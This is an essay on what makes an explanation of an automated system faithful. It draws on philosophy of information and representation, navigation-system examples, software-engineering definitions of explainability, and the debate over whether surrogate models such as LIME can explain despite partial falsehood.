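# Information, Misrepresentation and Explanation: What an Account of an Automated System Must Get Right

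## What it is to carry information and what it is to represent

An explanation of an automated system is a text, picture, sound or set of figures that helps someone understand something about the system, such as why it made a particular decision. Engineers want explanations to find and fix faults, and users want them to judge whether to trust a result. An explanation that gets the system wrong can fail both groups, even if it sounds sensible. How this can happen, and how much error an explanation can contain before it stops explaining, are questions for both computer science and the theory of information and representation, an older field within philosophy.

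*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) uses the example of a car navigation system that is meant to find the quickest way home. Its route leaves the freeway, follows a road with a lower speed limit and rejoins the freeway at the next junction. The detour looks pointless to the driver, and she wonders why the system chose it. The reason is an accident on the stretch of freeway that the route avoids. The system received a message about the accident over the Traffic Message Channel, a service that broadcasts traffic reports to navigation devices.

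Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the explanandum. Here it is a single decision, the detour, but it could have been how the system behaves in heavy traffic or how a driver can force it to keep to the freeway. Nobody explains a navigation system as a whole, only some aspect of it that somebody does not understand. Even a simple question can leave the explanandum unclear. A driver who asks why the fastest route does not continue along the freeway may want to know what is wrong with the freeway or how the system compares routes. Telling her about the accident answers only the first question.

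The audience also matters. Bohlender and Köhl define an explanation as something that makes a particular group of people understand the explanandum. The system's log of traffic messages contains the fact about the accident, and an engineer could find it there, but the log is too long and too technical for the average driver. A symbol on the map where the accident happened might be all she needs, while a spoken announcement would not help a deaf driver.

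### Two kinds of meaning

The log entry and the map symbol look nothing alike, but the system produced both because the same message reached the car. Without that message, it would have produced neither. This fact about their origin is different from the fact that a driver who sees the symbol, and knows how to read such maps, will conclude that there is an accident at that spot. The two facts are easy to confuse because they usually go together.

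Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished carrying information from representing by looking at how English speakers use the verb "to mean". Suppose a doctor says that a patient's spots mean measles. We can't agree with the doctor and then add that the patient doesn't have measles. If he doesn't, the spots did not mean measles, however much they seemed to. Likewise, if someone says that a budget means a hard year ahead and the year turns out easy, the budget did not mean a hard year. Grice called this natural meaning.

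His contrasting case is the bell on a bus, which the conductor rings three times to signal that the bus is full. A passenger who sees empty seats can say, without contradicting himself, that three rings mean the bus is full and that the conductor has made a mistake, because the rings keep their meaning even when the bus is half empty. Grice called this non-natural meaning and gave other marks of it. One can put what the rings mean in quotation marks ("the bus is full"), which makes no sense for the spots. One can also conclude from the rings that somebody meant something by them, or at least should have, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots.

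Another of Grice's examples compares two pictures. In one version, someone shows a husband a photograph of another man being too familiar with his wife, and in the other, a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would arouse the husband's suspicion even if he had come across it by accident. The drawing would do so only if he thought the person who drew it was trying to inform him of something and not just doodling. Grice therefore counted the drawing, but not the photograph, as a case of non-natural meaning. A drawing can also be a slander, showing a scene that never happened.

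### Information as dependence

Many philosophers now use the word "information" for what the spots give the doctor. One thing carries information about another when it would have been different had the other thing been different. In *Evolution and information*, Stegmann introduces the idea with the growth rings of a tree, which can reveal its age because a younger tree would have had fewer of them. Stegmann also describes a doorbell that rings only when someone is at the door. It would not have rung had nobody been there, so its ringing carries the information that somebody is.

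A signal can agree with a fact without depending on it. Dretske (1983), whose own theory explains this dependence in terms of laws and probabilities, gives two examples in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. In the first, a thermometer reads 72°F in his room while another person's room happens to be at 72°F too. The reading is correct for both rooms but carries information only about his, since a change in the other room would not have affected it. His example of tea leaves makes the same point about predictions. A fortune-teller who consults the leaves may describe someone's future correctly. But unless the arrangement of the leaves somehow depended on what that person was going to do, in the way a barometer depends on the weather, the leaves carried no information about it and the prediction was true only by luck.

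An object can carry information that nobody reads. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, borrows the example of the Weather Rock, a stone that hangs from a tree in the garden of an Australian club. A sign next to it tells visitors that when the rock is wet it is raining, and when it swings it is windy. The rock also expands and contracts with the temperature, so it carries information about temperature too, although hardly any visitor could extract it.

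On this understanding, information cannot be false. If nobody is at the door, a ringing doorbell cannot carry the information that somebody is. Philosophers call such a notion factive, meaning that it applies only when the thing it concerns is true or real. Knowledge is factive, for example, since nobody can know that it is raining when it is dry. Philosophers disagree about whether every useful notion of information is factive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes an influential theory from 1952 on which a false sentence can be highly informative.

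As Stegmann mentions, a cold spell can make a tree grow an extra ring. A forester who counts the rings of such a tree will think it is a year older than it is. On the factive reading, the error lies in the forester's conclusion that the extra ring marked another year, and the tree carried no false information.

### Representations and how they go wrong

A belief such as the forester's is a representation, and so are the three rings on the bus, the husband's unwelcome drawing and the symbol on the driver's screen. A representation is something with content, and its content is what it presents as being the case, such as that the tree is forty-one years old, that the bus is full, or that there has been an accident just past the junction. If things are that way, the representation is accurate. If they are not, it is a misrepresentation, but it is still a representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia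 of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) requires any theory of scientific representation to allow for this, and gives Thomson's early model of the atom as an example. The model is now considered inaccurate, but it is still a model of the atom.

A street map can combine dependence and content in one object. Bohlender and Köhl point out that a city's roads can appear on paper as a drawing or as a written text. Either carries information about which streets meet, provided that it was produced in the right way, because different streets would have led to a different drawing or text. When a cartographer works from a survey, the lines on the map depend on the streets. If the cartographer instead makes up a plausible town, the map carries no information about real streets, even if a town with exactly those streets exists, because its lines, like the tea leaves, do not depend on what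 they seem to describe.

Some features of the map don't depend on the city. Suppose the publisher prints the streets in red. Blue would have done just as well, so the colour carries no information about the roads. It isn't a mistake either, even though the roads are not red. Winther's *Models and Maps* recounts how the philosopher Philip Kitcher explained this using the London Underground map. A map comes with reading conventions, which connect the marks on the paper with things in the world and also settle which features of the display correspond to nothing. The Underground's tunnels do not have the colours of the lines on the map, and passengers who can read the map don't suppose that they do. The colours do identify the lines, so the same ink can have content in one respect and none in another. Kitcher went so far as to call the Underground map exact, not just approximately accurate, when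 it is read by its own conventions.

Now suppose the cartographer's hand slips and she draws a road across a park where there is none. Like the red ink, this line was not caused by any street. But by the map's conventions a line stands for a road, so the stray line has content, and that content is false. Unlike the red ink, it will mislead a driver who trusts it.

A map can also become wrong without any mistake in the drawing. The lines on a map from 1990 depended on the streets of 1990, and a historian can still learn about those streets from it. A driver who uses it to navigate the city today may find a shopping centre in the middle of her route. The map still carries information about the old city, but she is using it to represent the present one. To find the error, we have to know what the map is being used to represent, which depends on more than the ink and paper.

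Leaving something out is different from getting it wrong. Lewis Carroll and Jorge Luis Borges both wrote satires in which cartographers make a map as large as the country and people then abandon the map. The philosopher Nelson Goodman, whom Winther quotes, thought we should judge a map by whether it is "serviceable and accurate in the way intended", and added that nobody should blame a cartographer because his map does not turn green in the spring. Stephen Toulmin similarly argued that a mapmaker does not falsify her results by choosing a scale and a projection, since she could not make a map without them. The symbol on the driver's screen likewise leaves out the number of cars in the accident and the wording of the traffic message, but these omissions are not defects.

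Müller takes information to be whatever one can learn from the causal history of a thing, so information is always true, while a representation may be false. It follows, he writes, that a liar misrepresents the world but does not give anyone false information.

The distinction between carrying information and representing helps to locate what has gone wrong. Dretske observes that when a man says he will not come to a party, his words mean only that he will not come. His saying them may also carry the information that he dislikes the host, or that he can speak English. Suppose the man is lying and intends to come. His words are then false, so a listener cannot learn from them that he will not come. But his speaking still carries the information that he can speak English, and it may carry information about his motives to someone who knows him well.

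### What an explanation has to get right

The symbol on the driver's screen is a representation, so it can be wrong. It can be wrong in several ways, and some seem worse than others.

Suppose the manufacturer has programmed the system to show an accident symbol at every detour, whatever the cause. This evening an accident really did cause the detour, so the driver who sees the symbol believes something true. But the same symbol would have appeared if the system had been avoiding a toll or had made an arithmetic error. The symbol therefore carries no information about why the system chose this route. We may doubt that it gives her an explanation rather than a stock phrase that happened to fit.

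Or suppose the symbol does depend on the traffic messages, but the message was mistaken and the freeway is clear. Taken as a claim about the road, the symbol is false. But the driver asked about the route, and the system chose its detour because of that message. If she concludes that it was reacting to an accident report, she has understood the decision correctly. An explanation can therefore be wrong about the world but right about the system, or the reverse.

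In a milder case, the symbol is half a mile from the true spot, or its caption reads "freeway closed" when one lane is still open. Part of the content is false, but the driver may still know what she wanted to know, that trouble ahead made the usually slower road quicker.

An explanation doesn't have to be right in every respect. Some of its features, like the red ink, were never up for assessment, and small errors may do no harm. But it has to do more than satisfy the driver, since an invented traffic jam might satisfy her completely. The standard that separates good explanations from made-up stories lies somewhere between complete accuracy and mere satisfaction. To find it, we have to settle which parts of an explanation must be right, and what they must be right about, for it to explain.

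## The view that an explanation must carry the information it presents

On one view, an explanation must depend on the system it describes, as a surveyed map depends on the streets. Truth is not enough on this view, because an account might be true by accident. Bohlender and Köhl defend a version of this view. They add to their definition of an explanation a standard that separates faithful explanations from made-up stories.

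Under the full definition, a representation E of some information I explains an explanandum X to a target group G if and only if any representative member of G who processes E thereby comes to understand X. In the navigation case, X is the detour, I is the information that there is an accident on the freeway, E is the symbol on the screen and G is the average human driver. Processing can be reading, listening or unconsciously interpreting a picture. The definition specifies a representative member so that the symbol can still be an explanation for drivers in general even if one driver has never learned to read maps.

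A faithful explanation must meet three conditions. First, it must carry information about the explanandum. For Bohlender and Köhl, this means that the explanation depends causally on the explanandum, so if the system had left the freeway for another reason, the explanation would have been different. Second, the information must be relevant, meaning that it is what the target group needs in order to understand. Third, the explanation's content must match the information it carries.

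Relevance depends on the question. A symbol marking the other road as a country road carries information about that road and might help a driver who wonders how long the detour will take. But it is useless to someone who wants to know why a route is the shortest in miles, because the type of road makes no difference to its length.

### Four notices

Whether an explanation depends on the system's reason is separate from whether it is true, so there are four combinations. The table gives an example of each that a driver might see as her car leaves the freeway.

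| What the screen shows | The system's actual reason | Does the notice depend on the reason? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident symbol, triggered by accident messages | An accident | Yes | Yes |
| Accident symbol, triggered by roadworks messages | Roadworks | Yes | No |
| "Traffic ahead", shown at every detour | Heavy traffic | No | Yes |
| "Traffic ahead", shown at every detour | A toll | No | No |

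In the roadworks example, a programmer has swapped two icons, so a message about roadworks displays the accident symbol. The symbol still carries the information that there are roadworks, and an engineer who knew about the swap could work this out from the screen, but the average driver could not. For Bohlender and Köhl, what an explanation represents depends on its target group, so for drivers the symbol has the false content that there has been an accident.

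The case is less clear if the accident symbol is the only one the system has and appears for any obstruction. The symbol then carries the information that something is blocking the freeway, but not what it is. When there really is an accident, the driver is right about the obstruction because the symbol depends on it, but right about the accident by luck. A symbol can therefore be faithful in part of its content and not in the rest.

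Bohlender and Köhl mention that information theory sets a lower limit on the size of an explanation, which has to be large enough to carry the relevant information. Suppose the system leaves the freeway for eight different reasons, all equally common. Telling them apart takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the screen needs at least eight different notices. A notice that is the same at every detour carries zero bits about the reason, even when it is true. But if the programmer mixes up the notices so that each reason gets another reason's notice, every notice is false, yet the screen still carries all three bits because each reason still has its own notice. The calculation measures only how the notices depend on the reasons, so faithfulness needs a separate condition about content.

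### What a lucky explanation lacks

The canned notice is hardest to judge on an evening when traffic really is heavy, because the driver's belief about the detour is then true and it is harder to say what she is missing.

She will probably trust the same notice tomorrow, when it may be false. That is a good reason to redesign the notice, but it does not show that she lacks anything tonight.

A more promising comparison is someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. He has a true belief about the time, but most philosophers would deny that he knows the time. Similarly, the driver does not know why the system chose the detour. Whether she understands the detour is harder to say, because philosophers disagree about whether this kind of luck rules out understanding as it rules out knowledge. If it does, the notice has explained nothing; otherwise, it has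 explained tonight's detour as well as a faithful notice would have.

The notice also gives her no reason to rule out a fault in the system's arithmetic, even tonight, when there isn't one, because it appears at every detour. A notice that appeared only in response to traffic messages would give her such a reason. In practice this is probably the more serious problem, since a notice that would be the same with or without a fault does not help an engineer find faults or a user decide whether to trust a result. It matters much less to a driver who only wants to know what lies ahead.

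### Understanding and the feeling of it

Bohlender and Köhl's definition does not include the conditions on faithfulness. Although they take information to be factive, the words "of some information" do not guarantee truth, because almost anything meets this requirement. The canned notice, for example, carries the information that the system has left the freeway. The definition does not require this information to concern the reason for the detour, or the content of the notice to match the information.

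The accuracy requirement comes from the word "understand". A driver who reads "Traffic ahead" while the system is avoiding a toll may feel that she understands the detour. Bohlender and Köhl insist that this feeling is not enough, although they admit that it is hard to explain how genuine understanding differs from it. They suggest looking at what a person can do afterwards, for instance whether an engineer can find and fix a bug. They warn that this test can also mislead, because an engineer who is given the corrected code can fix the bug without understanding it.

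We could test the driver by asking what the system would have done on an empty freeway. If the system took the detour to avoid a toll, she will wrongly answer that it would have stayed on the freeway. But if there really was heavy traffic, the same canned notice leads her to the right answer. So the appeal to genuine understanding rules out the false notice but may allow one that is true by luck. To tell a lucky explanation from a faithful one, we would have to ask her about several detours with different causes.

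### Who can give a faithful explanation

Bohlender and Köhl call a system explainable to a group, in some respect, if there is a means of producing an explanation for that group. The means can be a person, another program or the system itself, which they then call self-explainable. A printed manual fits this description because its writers knew what the system could do before anyone switched it on. A driver can learn from the manual how to force the system to keep to the freeway, but not why the system left the freeway on a particular evening.

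To explain a single decision, the producer has to be a reliable source of information about that decision. Bohlender and Köhl think this presumably requires deep access to the system's internals. A passenger without such access might hear about the accident on the radio and tell the driver that the system is avoiding it. If the system had instead been avoiding a toll on the same stretch of freeway, he would have given the same explanation, because he relied on the radio report and the route, and both would have been the same.

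One way round this would be for the passenger to block the traffic message and watch whether the route changed. Without opening the device, he would learn whether the message had made a difference, but not how the system had compared the two routes. Access does not guarantee a faithful explanation either, since the program with the swapped icons can read every traffic message and still shows the wrong symbol.

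### Later definitions in software engineering

Much of the research on self-explaining systems does not define explainability. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of 105 studies, found at least an implicit definition in only 56 of them. However, researchers did build on Bohlender and Köhl's idea in requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that determines what a system must do before anyone builds it.

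Both men also co-wrote *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019), which treated explainability as a quality that a customer can demand of a system, like security or ease of use. Its definition of an explanation is close to the one above, but adds the context in which the explaining takes place and the aspect of X that the explanation concerns. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares this definition with three later ones, and introduces all four by calling an explanation a piece of information. There is an important difference between this and Bohlender and Köhl's wording, which called an explanation a representation of information.

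For *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) reviewed 229 papers and consulted six philosophers and psychologists before defining explainability. They count a system as explainable with respect to some aspect, to an addressee in a context, if and only if some explainer enables the addressee to understand that aspect by giving a "corpus of information". The definition does not require the information to be accurate or to depend on the system. One practical reason they give for relying on understanding is that researchers can measure it with questionnaires and usability tests.

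Such tests are limited by the tester's knowledge of the system. If the people who write the questionnaire believe the system was avoiding traffic, a driver who believes the same will get full marks, even if the system was really avoiding a toll.

Chazette and colleagues do mention accuracy elsewhere, in a list of 57 qualities of a system that explanations can affect. The list includes the accuracy of the user's mental model, which explanations can improve, and persuasiveness, since explanations can make users more likely to accept a recommendation. They also report that explanations sometimes lead users to agree with incorrect suggestions. Accuracy is thus a benefit that an explanation may bring, and no longer part of what makes it an explanation.

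*Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith 2022), a longer version of the work, considers a physician who explains the output of a diagnosis system to a patient. The definition allows for such a mediator, although the paper concentrates on systems that explain themselves directly. What the patient hears still depends on the system if the physician understood the system's own explanation and passes it on in simpler words, but not if he improvises a reason that suits the diagnosis. The patient would not notice the difference, and the definition excludes the improvised reason only if we deny that she has really understood.

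For some questions the omission does little harm. Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, adopted a simplified form of the definition by Chazette and colleagues and found 315 needs for explanation in a survey of 84 people. Some concerned how to perform an operation, such as how to quote a message in a group chat and reply to it. If the explanation is wrong, the user will find out when they try it and fail. Others concerned why the software behaved as it did, and a wrong answer to one of those questions may never be discovered.

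### Whether "correct" adds anything to "information"

Leue and colleagues restore a condition on accuracy. They first define an explanation as information that contributes to a person's understanding, and they treat understanding as having certain abilities. They then revise the definition to include only "provably correct information" whose contribution to understanding can be measured.

If information is factive, "correct" is redundant, since there is no incorrect information to exclude. "Provably" would still add something, because it demands assurance as well as truth. A thermometer carries information about a room's temperature whether or not anyone can prove that it does. But Leue and colleagues do not seem to use the factive notion. They call explanations based on "false information" undesirable, which implies that information can be false. Their "information" is closer to what Bohlender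 and Köhl call a representation, which can be false, so on that reading "correct" is not redundant.

They also concede that something can be an explanation without being correct. They include correctness in the definition because they think nobody wants incorrect explanations. They support this with a case study of a traffic management system at a junction. In one of its two scenarios, the driver of an emergency vehicle asks how to get through the junction quickly and safely, and receives a route with live pictures of the road. He needs the route to be right, but it is less clear that he needs a correct account of how the system chose it. The pictures help him check the road, not the system's reasoning. The researchers also wrote the scenarios themselves, so the case illustrates their requirement more than it tests it.

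The requirement of correctness comes from an earlier paper by one of the three, Schwammberger's *From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness* (2024). She calls an explanation correct if it can be deduced, for a given explanandum, from provably correct models of the system and descriptions of its environment. She calls an explanation good if it stems from a correct one and measurably helps its recipients to understand.

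The definition requires only that an explanation "can be deduced", so it still allows a canned notice that happens to be true. On an evening of heavy traffic, a correct model of the navigation system, together with its message log, may well entail that the system left the freeway because of traffic. The canned notice would then be correct by this definition, although nobody deduced it from anything. To exclude it, the definition would have to require that the explanation was in fact derived from the model. Schwammberger's method does derive explanations this way, but the definition does not require it.

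### Deducing explanations from a model

Schwammberger illustrates the method with a robot vacuum cleaner. Its designers already produce models of it, such as diagrams of its parts and of how they respond to signals. A program extracts an explanation model from these, a set of trees that link each action to its possible reasons. For example, the robot may have made an emergency stop because an obstacle was in its way and a sensor was obscured, or returned to its charging station because it was running out of energy. When someone needs an explanation, the system picks the path that applies, and another program puts it into words suited to the listener. Schwammberger prefers this to having engineers write the explanations by hand, which would take too long and lead to mistakes in a system with many parts.

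Deduction preserves truth, so whatever follows from true models is also true. But a proof about a model covers the general rules by which the robot works, and most requests for explanation concern a particular event. Suppose the owner asks why the robot did not clean the bedroom. Schwammberger mentions that a defective sensor may have spoiled the robot's map, or a cable may have been lying across the threshold. A correct model can include both possibilities, but someone or something has to find out which applied that day. If the robot relies on its own sensors for this, a defective sensor may also corrupt the explanation.

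The same limit applies to the navigation system. From a verified model and the message log, we can deduce that the system left the freeway because it received an accident message, but not that there was an accident, since the message may have been mistaken. Leue and colleagues accept a similar limit. They believe that provably correct models of systems are achievable, but expect models of the surroundings to contain idealizations, which are deliberate falsehoods that simplify a model. An explanation that relies on such a model is not certain to be true, even though they require provably correct models of both the system and its surroundings.

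The model can also differ from the system itself. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (Dominik and Drechsler, 2026) derives explanations from a written specification made up of short scenarios. Each scenario lists conditions and the behaviour that should follow. To explain an event, the method looks for scenarios with that outcome, selects those whose conditions best match what happened, and turns them into a sentence.

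One example is a computer processor that can store a certain kind of number only at memory addresses divisible by four. A program stores numbers at addresses 0, 12 and 24, then fails at 34. The method finds the scenario for this kind of failure and gives the explanation that 34 divided by four leaves a remainder of two. The explanation can also include the fact that address 24 caused no failure because 24 is divisible by four.

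Suppose that the processor has a manufacturing fault and rejects every address above 30. The method could select the same scenario and produce the same explanation, since 34 is not divisible by four. The explanation would have every number right but give the wrong reason for the failure. Only a further test, such as trying to store something at address 36, would reveal that the processor does not follow its specification. Dominik and Drechsler say that explanations of particular events are possible only if the system is close enough to its specification. An explanation derived from a specification describes how the system ought to work, so it carries information about how the system does work only to the extent that the system follows the specification.

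### Systems that learn

Many automated systems have no specification of this sort for their most important parts. A machine learning system adjusts many internal values until its outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody writes rules for what it should do in each case. The vacuum cleaner contains such a part, which learns a map of the home. A verified model of the remaining parts could explain that the robot avoided the bedroom doorway because its map showed a wall there, but not why the map showed a wall. Schwammberger lists explaining probabilistic AI as a challenge still to overcome, and Leue and colleagues say they deal with systems that correspond to models from the ground up.

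As stated, their requirement does not extend to learned systems. A different form of it might, because a trained system is an exact mathematical object even if nobody has specified what it should do. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that the best-known methods for explaining AI systems fail to provide sound explanations, and that researchers should replace them with methods that offer formal guarantees. An explanation with such a guarantee typically names some features of the input that are enough to determine the output. For a program that assesses loans, the explanation might be that the program refuses anyone with two missed payments and an income below a certain level, whatever else the application contains. If both conditions are needed to guarantee the refusal, the explanation also contains nothing redundant.

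A proof of this kind is about the trained program itself, so there can be no gap between a specification and the program. But it establishes only which inputs lead to which outputs, not the steps in between. Proofs also become much harder to find as systems grow. A more modest approach is to measure how correct an explanation is. *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them* (2025) proposes properties, mainly soundness and completeness, and metrics for judging explanations of a learned model's inputs and outputs. *Position: XAI Needs Formal Notions of Explanation Correctness* argues that popular explanation methods cannot reliably answer important questions about learned models and themselves need scrutiny.

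Bohlender and Köhl's own requirement is in one way easier to meet, because an explanation must depend on the system's reasons but nobody has to prove that it does. An explanation of a learned system could carry information about it without such a proof, just as thermometers carried information about temperature before anyone had a theory of heat. People would have to test whether the explanation changes when the system's reasons change.

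In another way, their requirement is very strict, since a faithful explanation must not misrepresent. A common way to explain a complex learned system is to fit a surrogate model, a much simpler model that imitates its outputs. The surrogate depends on the original, because a different original would have led to a different surrogate. But the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that a surrogate must be wrong about the original in some cases, since otherwise it could replace the original. If she is right, a surrogate that is presented as a full account of the original is unfaithful, even if it is wrong in only one case out of a hundred.

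## The view that a partly false account can still explain

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that we cannot fully trust a surrogate or the model it imitates, because the surrogate must be wrong somewhere. The imitated model is usually a black box, meaning it is too complicated for anyone to follow or its owner keeps its workings secret. If a surrogate agrees with the original 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether it is wrong.

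A surrogate can also mislead when it almost always agrees with the original. American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to the program's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. Because COMPAS is secret, she does not claim to know that it ignores race, only that ProPublica could not show from its model that COMPAS depends on race. She would rather call such models summaries of predictions than explanations.

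She proposes making important decisions with models that people can read. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Where such a replacement exists, nobody needs a surrogate. But she grants that neural networks, which are large webs of simple calculations tuned on examples, have a major advantage in tasks such as recognizing images. For systems we cannot yet replace, it matters whether a surrogate that is wrong in some cases can explain anything.

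### How LIME fits a surrogate

Much of the philosophical debate concerns LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain one output at a time. They accept that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, so they require only that it match the model's behaviour near the case being explained. If a system predicts that a patient has flu, for example, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

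To explain how a program classified a piece of text, LIME makes many variants of the text by deleting words at random and records the program's output for each. It then fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original text. The model assigns a number to each word and adds up the numbers of the words that are present. The words and their numbers form the explanation.

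In symbols, let f be the original model, x the input and G a family of simple models. LIME's explanation ξ(x) is

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimizes L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here L measures how badly the surrogate g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For linear surrogates,

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the variants, and z′ is the variant z written as a list of which words are present. For each variant, LIME squares the difference between the two models' outputs and multiplies the square by a weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is the distance between the variant and the original text, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. Ω is zero if the surrogate uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more, which limits the explanation to K words.

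We can see where errors come from in a small example. Suppose a program counts a film review as positive only if it contains both "not" and "bad", and we want to explain why it accepted the review "not bad". Its output is 1 for the whole review and 0 for either word alone. We give the whole review a weight of 1 and each single word a weight of 0.5. By symmetry, the surrogate gives both words the same number w, and the penalty to minimize is (1 − 2w)² + w², which is smallest at w = 0.4. The surrogate's output is then 0.8 for the whole review, which is fairly close, but 0.4 for "bad" alone, where the program's output is 0. The explanation correctly includes both words but wrongly presents them as separate contributions, since neither word has any effect without the other.

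Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear surrogate, though LIME can estimate how well its surrogate fits and report this to the user. LIME also cannot capture some patterns. If a program classes photographs as retro because of their sepia tint, no list of image patches will explain its choices. LIME's random sampling is another source of error. Ribeiro and colleagues thought their method fairly robust to it, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists it among the sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations that users should not overlook.

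### Falsehoods that are "true enough"

Physicists often use false models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its amount n and temperature T, where R is a constant. The model behind the law assumes that molecules take up almost no room and do not attract each other. No real gas is like this, but a student who learns the law seems to gain some understanding of why a sealed can bursts in a fire.

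How much the falsehood matters depends on the state of the gas. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 24-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of about 1.04 bar. The van der Waals equation, which allows for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, gives a pressure less than half a percent lower. In a 0.24-litre container at the same temperature, the ideal gas law gives 104 bar and the van der Waals equation about 63.

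The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls idealizations of this kind "felicitous falsehoods", and the models that contain them "true enough". In her account, quoted in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020), a model can be true enough because it is approximately true, because it departs from the truth only in irrelevant respects, or because it is false only in cases we don't care about. Whether a model is true enough therefore depends on what someone wants it for. But once an engineer has said which gas she is storing and how large an error she can accept, whether the ideal gas law is accurate enough depends on how the gas behaves, not on her.

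Páez applies this idea to machine learning. He accepts the traditional view that scientific explanations must be true, because otherwise the discredited theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston would still explain fires. But he thinks nobody can meet this condition for an opaque neural network. He concludes that researchers should stop looking for explanations in this strict sense and aim for understanding, which he thinks can rest on falsehoods. A good surrogate would then help us understand a system without strictly explaining it.

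Páez's reasons for thinking that truth is out of reach are open to question. He points out that training involves random choices and that nobody can trace a network's successes and failures to particular paths through it. In a later book chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, he adds that many different sets of internal values would perform equally well, so we can't verify which set produced a given output. But a network whose training involved chance can still give the same output for the same input every time, and Páez writes in the same chapter that a trained model does not behave stochastically. Because many sets of values would perform equally well, we can't work out a network's values from its training data, but its owner can still read them off the computer.

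The chapter is a reply to the philosophers Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher. They hold that a list of all the internal values, together with the input, explains the output however long the list is. Such a list could be entirely true, but the effect of each input depends on all the others, and nobody can look at millions of numbers and see why the system refused a loan. Bohlender and Köhl's definition requires an explanation to make its audience understand, so by that definition the list explains nothing to anyone. The difficulty is probably that we cannot take in the truth about a network, even when we have it.

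Páez also considers a direct argument, from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, that understanding requires truth. A homeowner who believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring, clearly doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez answers with the example of an engineer who uses Newton's physics to investigate why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is false, strictly speaking, but we would hardly say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse.

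The homeowner is wrong about the cause, whereas the engineer may be right that a corroded joint gave way and wrong only about the exact laws governing the forces on it. We can therefore accept both verdicts. Together they favour a position that Páez attributes to "moderate factivists", who require the central claims to be true but not the rest. For a surrogate, the central claim is presumably about which input features the system relied on.

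### Surrogates as idealized models

Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) gives the most detailed defence of surrogates along these lines. He responds to the charge that surrogates offer rationalizations, which he attributes to Rudin and to Boris Babic and colleagues, who call such explanations "fool's gold". He accepts the two facts behind the charge, that a surrogate works differently from the original and that it sometimes gives a different output. But he argues that a model can have both defects and still give us significant understanding, as the ideal gas law does.

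He borrows a more extreme example from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. Vampire bats must feed every night, and a bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that has not. Biologists use a model to explain how this habit could have evolved. In the model, pairs of bats meet repeatedly and do better in the long run by returning favours. The model assumes that the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. These assumptions are far from true of bats, but they remove the accidents of inheritance that would otherwise hide the advantage of returning favours.

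Fleisher finds three benefits in idealizations like these and argues that LIME has all of them. First, they make a model simple enough to grasp, as LIME does by using a linear model. Second, they show what makes no difference by giving it an obviously false value, such as zero for the forces between molecules. LIME similarly greys out the unimportant parts of an image. Third, they focus on the pattern that interests us and ignore others. LIME looks mainly at small changes to the input, so a loan applicant might learn that a slightly higher income would have helped her, but not how an enormous change in her debts would have affected the decision.

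He also describes a case in which the method found a real fault. A program seemed good at telling wolves from huskies in photographs. LIME's explanations highlighted the snow in the background, because the wolves in the training pictures tended to stand in snow. The program did not compute anything like LIME's linear sum, but an engineer who saw the highlighted snow would learn something true about the program and know what to fix.

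The comparison with physics is less convincing for flagging. Physicists can calculate how much the forces between molecules contribute at low pressure, so they know it is safe to set those forces to zero. LIME sets a feature to zero if it is not among the K selected for the surrogate. A feature may be left out because it made no difference or because K was too small, and the grey area in the picture looks the same in both cases.

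Fleisher recognizes that anyone can build a simple model that is merely false. He thinks we should judge surrogates as we judge other scientific models, by how well they predict and explain. He concedes that successful uses may be rare at present by that standard. Different methods often pick out different features as most important to the same output, and some methods are easy to fool. He argues that a surrogate can give real understanding, but he doesn't claim that most existing surrogates do.

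### What those who require truth say about idealization

Michael Strevens holds that scientific understanding requires explanation, and Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding why something happened means knowing an explanation of it. If we can know only what is true, Khalifa's view seems to rule out understanding through the ideal gas law.

They answer that only the true parts of an idealized model explain. For Strevens, an explanation should contain only difference-makers, the factors that would have changed the outcome had they been different. To find them, we remove details from a full account for as long as what remains still entails the outcome. An idealization may distort only the details this test would remove. A physicist who sets the forces between gas molecules to zero correctly conveys that they make no difference worth mentioning at low pressure. The model also correctly represents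 the pressure as depending on the volume, the temperature and the amount of gas. Emily Sullivan and Khalifa, who introduced the term "flagging", likewise hold that the true parts of a model provide the understanding and that the false parts are only convenient.

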